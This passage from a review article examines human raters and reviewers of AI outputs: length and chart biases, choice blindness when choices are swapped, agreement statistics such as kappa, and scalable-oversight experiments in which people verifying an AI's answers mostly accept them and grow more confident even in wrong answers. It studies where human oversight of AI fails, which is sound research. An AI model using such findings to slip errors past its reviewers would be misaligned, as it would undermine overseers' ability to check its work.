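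The study revealed little about individual participants, because a typical participant had only six conversations. When the researchers randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and used each half to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.02). Other statistical evidence suggested that people differed in how they treated length, but the researchers could not identify who relied on it most.

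Length may also matter less for other kinds of output. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a website where people submit their own data and compare reports from two AI systems, whose names are hidden until the vote. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes. The researchers tested nine features together, accounting for which models were competing. Reports with more figures, more tables and longer running times were more likely to win, but word count had no clear effect of its own. If two reports were otherwise evenly matched, one with a standard deviation more figures would have about a 63% chance of winning.

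Users could also tick reasons for their votes. Among the 1,751 votes with reasons, 60.9% cited completeness, 48.5% accuracy and 31.8% better charts. Many users thus openly credited the charts, and they may have been right, since a good chart can make a report more useful. The most relevant votes for testing self-knowledge are those where the user ticked only "more accurate" for a report that also had more charts. If extra charts still predicted the winner among those votes, that would suggest an unnoticed influence, but Sun and colleagues did not report this analysis.

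In 37 pairs of reports, three AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 pairs (40.5%). This suggests that better figures may outweigh correctness, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 56%. Also, no human statistician checked the AI judges' decisions about which report was more correct.

None of these studies asked raters how biased they thought other raters were. A brief literature search also found no study that gave the bias blind spot scale to people who rate AI outputs. The nearest match was *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024), a review of research on annotators' cognitive biases. The blind spot has appeared in so many other groups that these raters very probably have it too, but nobody seems to have measured its size in them.

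### Felt and actual influence in other tasks

Researchers have more directly compared how much people felt influenced with how much they actually were, in experiments where AI systems gave them advice or information. The participants judged moral dilemmas, moving dots or products for sale, not the quality of an AI output.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked people whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. The researchers first gave each participant advice written by ChatGPT, chosen at random to argue for or against the sacrifice. The advice shifted people's judgements, yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it.

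Many of the 80% could have been right, since advice that sways a minority can still shift the average. So the researchers worked out what judgements the participants thought they would have made alone. If people could correctly discount the advice, these imagined judgements would not depend on which advice they had read. But when people knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, it affected their imagined judgements at least as much as their real ones.

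Krügel and colleagues also asked about the other participants, and 67% said the others would have made the same judgements without advice, compared with 80% who said this of themselves. The difference may reflect a blind spot, but someone could also correctly believe that they had ignored the advice and that some of the others had not. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly identify both the advice and its source. They had planned this in advance, but people who remember advice well may respond to it differently.

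An audit of raters could use imagined judgements. The researcher would take two different answers, A and B, and lengthen A for half the raters and B for the other half. After choosing, the raters would say which answer they would have picked if both had been short. If they can discount length, the two groups should give similar replies. This design also avoids asking raters to choose between two versions of the same answer, which might make them suspicious.

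In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that people may notice some influences more readily than others. They showed 120 people arrays of moving dots and asked what percentage were moving from left to right. Participants worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always right, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so the algorithm could influence that estimate only through what they had learned on earlier trials.

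Working with the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with the biased one raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. These changes were about equally large when put on a common scale, but participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Perhaps people find it easier to acknowledge an influence they approve of. A rater might similarly admit that an answer's citations had swayed them but not that its length had.

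Another possible explanation is that participants were thinking of their deliberate reliance on the algorithm when they answered the question about influence. On each trial, they also chose how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint estimate. Glickman and Sharot instead measured changes in the estimates that people made on their own.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then again after an AI summary of customer reviews and after a set of actual reviews. Some saw the summary first, and others saw the reviews first. The researchers measured each source's influence by the change in rating after it. At the end, participants ranked the sources by helpfulness.

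Participants' rankings agreed with the measured influence about two-thirds of the time. In about 28% of cases, the AI summary had moved the rating more than the reviews had, but the participant ranked the reviews higher. The opposite mistake occurred in only about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues concluded that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers had not planned the comparison, and they asked about helpfulness rather than influence. A review can be helpful by confirming an opinion without changing it. Whichever source came first also had more room to change the rating. And participants ranked the reviews above the summary about 84% of the time, so nearly all their errors would be ones that underrated the summary. A general preference for human reviews could have produced much of this pattern.

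The main evidence that people do know what drives their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes. For the average participant, the correlation between the weight they said they gave each attribute and the weight estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

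The participants could see every attribute listed beside each option, such as the size of the home or the amount of traffic nearby. Raters do not normally see an answer's length or tone listed this way, so these results are a better guide to how well raters know the weight they give to named criteria than to how well they know the weight they give to length or tone.

Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to other people and asked them to work out the weights. The participants estimated their own weights more accurately than these observers did, which suggests that they were not merely inferring their reasons from their behaviour. An audit could include the same check. If observers who see only a rater's choices estimate the effect of length better than the rater does, the record of those choices would be a better guide for the rater than introspection.

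### Swapping a rater's choice

Testing for choice blindness requires a different method, in which the researcher secretly swaps some of the participants' choices. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to compare 20 pairs of AI responses. On half the trials, participants then had to justify their choice on a page that showed only the response they had selected. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their selection.

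Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%) and missed the rest. Wu then used language models to identify what each justification referred to, and checked the results by hand.

| What the justification referred to | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

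Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly show people defending a response they had rejected. One participant chose an account of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which confused Lucifer with the planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 69 justifications that matched the original choice are harder to interpret, because these participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing, or may have written from memory without reading the page carefully. The remaining 71 were remarks such as "Good response. I like it", which could apply to almost any response.

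The sample was small, and the 200 swaps were not independent. All 18 objections came from 11 people. If every participant had been equally likely to notice, about 34 of the 50 would have missed all four swaps, but 39 did. The published interval of 86% to 94% treats the swaps as independent, so it is probably somewhat too narrow. Even a wider interval would mean that people missed most of the swaps.

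The participants also had good reason to trust the page. Someone who sees an unexpected response may assume they clicked the wrong button, and these participants had less chance to check than raters on professional platforms, which often keep both responses visible. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many of their choices may have been close to random, and a person who barely prefers one response has little reason to remember or defend it.

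Some people may have noticed more than they reported. When answers to a later questionnaire are counted, 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had not objected to any at the time. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 64 people choose between photographs and found that their pupils widened when they saw a swapped photograph, whether or not they reported the swap. The researchers concluded that people usually detect swaps but hesitate to mention them. They also found that the results depended strongly on how different the two options were.

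Wider pupils don't prove that someone consciously noticed a swap, because the body can react to something unexpected before the person can say what was wrong. But together with the replies to Wu's questionnaire, the pupil finding suggests that 91% overstates how often raters were unaware. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because a false label stays in the data if the rater notices it but says nothing. Wu also tested separately how such labels affect reward models. The argument is fair as a point about the data, but a rater who notices a swap without reporting it still knows what they chose.

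Wu did not vary the length or tone of the responses, or ask raters whether such features had affected their choices, so the experiment can't show whether raters who miss swaps also underestimate the influence of length. To find out, a researcher could give the same raters a self-report audit and a few swaps, keeping both responses visible and paying the raters for each error they report.

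## What agreement and disagreement between raters can show

Self-report audits and swapped choices take planning. Developers more often check their raters by giving several of them the same items and measuring how often they agree. This is inexpensive and doesn't depend on the raters' self-knowledge, but raters who agree may share a bias that none of them has noticed.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

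Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each check the same 100 AI answers, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They pass the same 82 answers and fail the same 2, so their raw agreement is 84%. If each had assigned 90 passes and 10 fails at random, they would have agreed on about 82%, because $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

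Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here kappa is $(0.84 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each rater had passed half of the answers and they had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68.

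In *BAIT*, a 2026 benchmark, two annotators searched 50 news articles for passages that might trigger readers' cognitive biases. For the bandwagon effect, the pull of what everyone else thinks, one marked three articles and the other four. *BAIT* reports that they agreed on 45 of the 50 articles, yet kappa was only 0.23. These figures imply that they had just one marked article in common, and that their other 44 agreements were on articles neither had marked.

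A low kappa on such lopsided data doesn't prove that the annotators were careless, since there were so few positive cases to agree on. In *Counting on Consensus*, James lists label imbalance among the factors that affect reliability estimates. For this reason, *Play Favorites* (2025) also reports raw agreement for its ratings of AI answers. All three trained raters agreed 81% of the time. It is best to give both figures, along with how common each label was.

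How ties are counted can matter even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. Agreement rose to 90% when only opposite preferences counted as disagreement, because in most mismatches one annotator saw a tie where the other saw a winner.

Some raters give more generous numerical scores than others. Three raters in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their scores had weak positive correlations of 0.17 to 0.18, which ignore any constant difference in generosity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with several raters and ordered scales, was 0.014, or practically no agreement. Generosity matters less if the developer only wants to know which of two responses each rater scored higher, because it affects both scores.

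No single level of agreement is appropriate for every task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people classified texts. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven.

Raters' impressions of how well they agree are a poor substitute for these statistics. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), 23 groups of students labelled data, and most students said their group had reached consensus. The average kappa was 0.62, which leaves a fair amount of disagreement. Two groups scored below 0.40, and neither seems to have reported notable disagreement. The students may just have used "consensus" loosely.

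### Why raters disagree

Suppose two raters disagree about whether a short or a long answer to a tax law question is better. One may have clicked without reading. The instructions may have been ambiguous, so that one rater chose the more accurate answer and the other chose the one a client could follow more easily. The raters may have different values, with one caring more about completeness and the other about the reader's time. Or they may have different biases, so that one favored length and the other a confident tone, although both meant to judge only accuracy.

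The disagreement looks the same in the data whatever its cause, so a developer needs other evidence to identify it.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater fails very easy items, or often changes answers when judging the same item again |
| Ambiguous instructions | Disagreement falls when the developer clarifies the instructions |
| Differing values | Disagreement survives clear instructions, and the raters defend different priorities |
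| Differing biases | Matched pairs show that an irrelevant feature sways some raters more than others |

These causes can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and gives the example of ambiguous wording that different groups interpret differently. Gautam and Srinath warn that badly designed instructions can bias annotators.

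Disagreement is common in the data that developers use to train models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings in two large datasets. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four ratings per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Kappa, in a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The main public release of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement, so developers who used it would not have seen how divided the raters were.

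Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. They attributed the disagreement at least partly to length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, to formatting in 20% and 32%, and to errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste, not raters' mistakes.

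That conclusion goes further than their method allows, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters or varying the length. When one answer about necklaces has 356 words and the other 53, length is a natural explanation, but it may not be the true one. Even if length did matter, the preference label would be the same whether a rater picked the longer answer because they like detail, which is a preference, or because its length made it seem more accurate, which is a bias.

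### When raters disagree with themselves

Raters can change their minds, so some disagreement between them may not reflect a lasting difference. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should measure each rater's consistency over time, which few had done, as well as agreement between raters.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested whether people make the same choice between AI responses when asked again. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One response drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%).

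| First choice | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so not every mismatch was a reversal. There were also only 75 choices. Even if they were independent, the true rate could be between about 57% and 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

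A simple model shows what 68% would mean for agreement between raters. Suppose there are no ties, and each time a rater sees a pair, they pick their usual favourite with probability $p$. The chance of making the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. So someone who goes against their usual preference one time in five will make the same choice both times in 68% of cases. Two raters with identical preferences and the same degree of inconsistency would also agree 68% of the time. A developer who saw them disagree on about a third of pairs might wrongly conclude that they had different tastes.

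Experts can be inconsistent too, at least when a task calls for interpretation. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, such as "disruption" or "return", three times per myth at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the expert's own labels from different rounds was low (kappa of 0.17 to 0.29), although the expert had devised the labelling scheme. The changes were not simply careless, since in two of the myths the expert often began the same function one step earlier or later than before. The study covers one person doing a very unusual task, so it is weak evidence of how consistent raters of AI answers are.

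Repeated judgements can help find careless raters, but they can't rule out bias, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

### Who the raters are

If disagreement reflects differing values, it may follow differences in age, politics or background. To check this, researchers need many ratings per item and information about who gave each one. DICES, a 2023 dataset about the safety of AI conversations, was an early attempt to supply both. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one part of it, DICES-350, has over 100 safety judgements per conversation from raters of different backgrounds. PRISM, the dataset in which longer responses tended to get higher ratings, also links ratings to the people who gave them and what they said they valued.

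In research on offensive language, Gautam and Srinath describe a 2019 finding by Maarten Sap and colleagues that annotators may mistake harmless banter for hate speech if they don't know how the speakers' community talks. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and another group of colleagues linked toxicity ratings to annotators' beliefs as well as their identities. One idea in this literature is that conservatives pay more attention to coarse language. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), by Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, found a small difference in that direction. Republicans marked 94% of general political comments containing a common swear word as offensive, while Democrats marked 88%.

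Whether that difference is a bias depends on the task. If the developer wants to know what offends people, both groups are reporting accurately. If the instructions say to ignore swearing and look for threats, annotators who react to the swearing are biased.

The largest recent study of who prefers which AI model is HUMAINE, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The researchers asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, grouped into 22 overlapping demographic groups, to compare 28 models that newer ones have since overtaken. Preferences varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from Mistral came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those 55 and over.

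These differences don't necessarily mean that older and younger people have different standards. Participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have been asking for different things. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate statistically, so their ranks could easily shift. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and so benefits if developers want more representative samples.

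Other evidence suggests that demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) measured how well people agreed on which political comments were offensive in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*. On a kappa-like measure, agreement was 0.18 among Democrats and 0.15 between Democrats and everyone else. Republicans agreed with one another slightly less (0.14) than with everyone else (0.15). Even on a panel with the right mix of parties, most of the disagreement would therefore remain unexplained.

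In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters judged which of two actions was preferable in various situations. Demographic groups favoured actions showing a given trait at similar rates. But groups with similar overall rates can still disagree about particular situations. For example, two groups could each favour the more assertive action half the time without ever favouring it in the same situation.

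### How raters can agree and be wrong

When raters disagree, the developer can tell that someone may be mistaken, but a bias that all the raters share produces no disagreement. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of answers and always pick the longer one, which is worse in 30 of the pairs. They agree on every pair, and kappa is 1 as long as the longer answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. Yet they are right only 70% of the time, and adding more raters with the same habit would not change that.

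Now suppose three raters are also each right 70% of the time, but make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such raters, this rises to about 84%. But any two of them agree on only 58% of pairs of answers ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), and kappa is 0.16 if each answer is the better one about equally often. Of the two panels, a developer who chose the one with higher agreement would pick the less accurate one.

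Real panels usually fall between these extremes, with errors that are partly shared. Amin and colleagues give a formula for numerical estimates. If $b$ is the raters' average bias, $V$ is the variance of their individual errors around it, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, then the average of $k$ raters has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}.$$

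Adding raters reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose raters score a long answer 10 points too high on average on a 100-point scale, and their errors have a variance of 400 and a correlation of 0.25 between raters. The expected squared error of the average score is 500 with one rater and 230 with ten. With any number of raters, it can't fall below 200, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 points.

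Raters can make the same mistakes because they share assumptions, as well as because of features such as length. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, warns that annotators can agree closely about which students are engaged while overlooking those who are engaged but quiet. Raters can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected people's explanations for their judgements about whether one statement follows from another. In about 13% of the dataset, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently.

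Agreement is still useful when raters are mostly right. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI model can replace one human annotator, based on whether the panel's agreement holds up after the switch. On a set of items with known answers, the human annotators averaged 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine AI set-ups that were at least as accurate as the humans passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the test's success depended on the humans' accuracy, which the researchers could check only because they already had the answers.

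### Predicting how others would judge

In vicarious rating, raters predict how other people would judge an item, and usually also judge it themselves. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States how offensive they found comments on news videos, and how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find them. The researchers then compared each group's majority predictions with the other groups' actual majority judgements.

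The results for comments about abortion show people agreeing with one another about something they got wrong. This table shows kappa for predictions of what Democrats would find offensive.

| Topic of comments | Republicans' and Independents' predictions, compared with each other | Republicans' predictions, compared with Democrats' own views | Independents' predictions, compared with Democrats' own views |
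|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General politics | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Abortion | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Guns | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

On abortion, Republicans and Independents made similar predictions about what offends Democrats (kappa = 0.57), but those predictions matched Democrats' own views no better than chance. A developer who had only the predictions might have taken that agreement as a sign of quality.

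Democrats' own views are an uncertain standard, though. The researchers guaranteed only six raters from each group per comment, and Pandita and colleagues found that Democrats often disagreed among themselves about comments in this dataset. Another six Democrats might have produced the opposite majority on many comments. That could explain some of the apparent failure to predict their views, but not the agreement between the two groups of predictors.

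Amin and colleagues used larger groups. For each of 120 online comments, at least 50 people from a given gender group said whether they personally found it toxic, and other people predicted what percentage of that group would. The predictions were too low on average. Averaging several people's predictions reduced the error at first, but the benefit soon levelled off, as the formula implies it would if people share a bias or make correlated errors.

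A rater's own judgement can differ from their prediction of another group's judgement without either being wrong. A Republican who finds a comment harmless but expects it to offend Democrats may be right about both, though only Democrats' actual ratings can show whether the prediction is correct.

Researchers already use a form of vicarious rating when they ask raters in a self-report audit how often length decided other raters' choices. They could also ask raters to predict how often others will pick the longer of two matched answers, and compare that prediction directly with the longer answers' actual win rate.

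Asking raters to predict others' ratings may also reveal opinions they are reluctant to state as their own. Pandita and colleagues compare this method, vicarious rating, to Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their opinion and how common they think it is. Bayesian truth serum assumes that people overestimate how many others share their views. If they do, a rater's prediction about others partly reflects the rater's own opinion, and a small gap between the two may mean only that the rater assumed others would agree.

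### Whether disagreement is error or information

Developers have traditionally treated disagreement as error and taken a majority vote. This makes sense when there is a right answer. If a tax answer cites a repealed law and one of three raters fails to notice, that rater has made a mistake rather than offered a useful perspective. Disagreement between red-teamers over whether an attack succeeded is often error too. Even on matters of taste, raters who contradict their own ratings three days later must be adding some noise, and voting reduces noise when errors are independent.

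Other researchers see disagreement as information. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold. A text may be ambiguous, or more than one label may be correct. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) cautions that no single combined label for a toxic comment will suit every demographic group. On this view, a majority vote discards the fact that a response pleases some people and offends others, which a developer may need to know. This view also supports recruiting a mixed panel of raters.

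In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove labelling errors while keeping genuine differences between annotators. They call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen a different one can still accept reasoning that leads to it. They used language models to screen labels describing the emotions and moral values expressed in texts. The models rejected combined labels more often than individual annotators' labels, which suggests that combining people's judgements can produce a label that fits the text worse than the individual labels did. But this depends on how well the models can identify reasonable labels.

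Both approaches can miss a bias that raters don't notice in themselves. Suppose two raters choose the long tax answer because its length makes it seem more accurate, while a third checks the law and chooses the short one. A majority vote would overrule the only rater not swayed by length. All three choices would probably pass a test of reasonableness, since accuracy is a good reason to prefer an answer.

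## Reviewing an answer the AI has already given

Unlike a rater who can compare two answers, a reviewer usually has only one and must decide whether to accept it. Suppose an AI has told a client that the cost of a home office is tax-deductible, and a tax lawyer has to check this. The lawyer has the AI's conclusion and reasons before opening a statute, and these influence what the lawyer looks for.

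### How the answer steers the search

*CogBias* (2026) describes three forms of confirmation bias that the psychologist Joshua Klayman distinguished in 1995. People test the cases in which their hypothesis predicts success, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, and remember the evidence that supports it. The lawyer might search for rules that allow the deduction, read a vague rule as covering this client, and later forget an exception.

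The classic demonstration is Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, in which people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects that the rule is "add two each time" tends to propose a set like 8-10-12 and learns that it fits. But the real rule was any three increasing numbers, so only a set that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1-2-3, could expose the mistake.

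Some people check an AI's answer only when something looks wrong, so they miss the errors that are hardest to spot. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), several users said they always verified AI answers, at least for academic or professional work, and a quarter said it depended on the consequences of a mistake. But others relied on intuition, and one checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear.

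Even a reviewer who does search may misjudge what it means to find nothing wrong. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a quick search turns up an apparent contradiction for 20% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the reviewer finds no contradiction, the probability that the answer is right becomes

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.95}{0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.80} \approx 0.78.$$

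The search has barely changed the probability that the answer is right. If it would have exposed 90% of wrong answers, finding nothing would have raised that probability to 97%. A reviewer who mistakes the weaker search for the stronger one will be far too confident.

The same example gives a way to test reviewers. When the quick search does find a contradiction, the probability that the answer is correct falls to 43%. So when the AI is wrong, the confidence of a reviewer who weighs the evidence correctly will rise from 75% to 78% four times in five and fall to 43% the rest of the time, for an average of 71%. If reviewers grow more confident in wrong answers on average, they are probably searching badly or misinterpreting what they find.

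### An early success and its reanalysis

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports encouraging results from one of the first experiments on scalable oversight. Non-experts answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read them. On both tasks, people using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

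Those results came from only four people per task. The researchers had recruited five for each, but left out one from each group who did so well unaided (84% and 89%) that they didn't need the chatbot's knowledge. Bowman and colleagues thought people could overcome some of the chatbot's faults by questioning it, for example by checking whether it was consistent.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the exam transcripts and found that people had sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering incorrectly, and that they did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model. The researchers suggested a less flattering explanation for the exam results, which is that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

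That strategy can beat the chatbot without any real checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the chatbot gets 75% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.80$, five percentage points better than the chatbot alone. But the person has caught no errors on unfamiliar questions, and the advantage disappears once the chatbot correctly answers every question the person can.

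People may have sent more messages about harder questions, so the reanalysis doesn't show that questioning a chatbot is useless. It also doesn't explain the results for the stories, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy and people could hardly have known the answers beforehand.

### Researching an answer that may be wrong

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and asked each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, talked to an early version of GPT-3.5, and answered again. They could not consult other sources. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both options before the conversation began.

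The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who used it without seeing the arguments were right 69% of the time, reliably worse than the model. Those who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model alone. The arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall, but in an unplanned analysis, they did help when the model was wrong.

An extended version of the paper (2025) examines the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the model had got the question wrong when asked directly. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from the model's responses. So some people can catch errors by questioning a model, though they would find fewer contradictions if the model were consistently wrong.

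In the main experiment, participants had more time and could use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each, again on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave a second estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a third. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

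Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they might research to check its answer.

| How the question was answered | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Always accepting the AI's answer | 75% |
| AI's answer, then research | 74% |
| AI's answer and suggested questions, then research | 73% |
| Research without any AI (10 people) | 73% |

Despite that research, participants did no better on average than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. The ten people who worked without AI did about as well on average, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The scores of people who saw the AI's answers clustered around the AI's own score of 75%, as they would if most people usually accepted its answers.

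Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among those who stood to earn $15 for every correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But a reviewer who weighed the evidence correctly should have become less confident in the wrong answers on average.

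Participants' written explanations suggest why this happened. They often said they trusted the AI's answer more because they had found nothing that contradicted it. One person, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". On a hard question of medicine or law, a layperson may well find no contradiction in 20 minutes even if the answer is wrong.

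Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, which is plausible but not the only possibility. The AI was wrong on just 12 questions, and the easily found sources on those questions may have been misleading to anyone. Participants may also have been too cautious when they first read the AI's answer, then become more willing to rely on its track record once they realised how hard the question was. A stronger test would randomly assign people to research the same questions before or after seeing the answer. The results from the ten people who worked without AI can't settle this, because the researchers recruited them separately and did not report how they did on those 12 questions.

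The suggested questions had no clear benefit. Among the first 67 participants, those who received them did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, for whom the researchers had changed the instructions and added the bonuses. Experts reviewed the questions suggested for the 12 wrong answers and thought that only 39% would help a non-expert find the right answer. Better questions might work, but a model that can't locate its own error may not write them reliably.

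Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods on two-option questions with non-experts. They say their results reveal little about more elaborate methods such as multi-turn debate, and that confirmation bias may be weaker when reviewers are experts or answers are easier to check.

Showing reviewers evidence against an AI's answer may not be enough to change their minds, even if they are experts. DHInsights, a health technology publication, describes experiments in which doctors judged a treatment after an AI had classified patients by how sensitive they were to it. The doctors stuck to the AI's mistaken classification despite contrary evidence, and did no better than laypeople had in an earlier study. AI reviewers may have a similar problem. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that giving AI agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched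 reduced their accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points. Instructions that led agents to open more of the contrary evidence did not necessarily make them more accurate.

### Harsh grades from an AI

Checking the answer was hard in those experiments, but *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave professionals a much easier task. It asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade a student's exercise that came with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the fair grade by counting.

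The researchers randomly assigned teachers to see either four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, or one, for which it was 2. The proposed grade of 5 was therefore too harsh in the first case and too lenient in the second. The researchers also randomly attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI grading system. They then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

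When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points to the error (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error under the human label. Teachers left roughly half of the original error in place even when they thought a colleague had proposed the grade.

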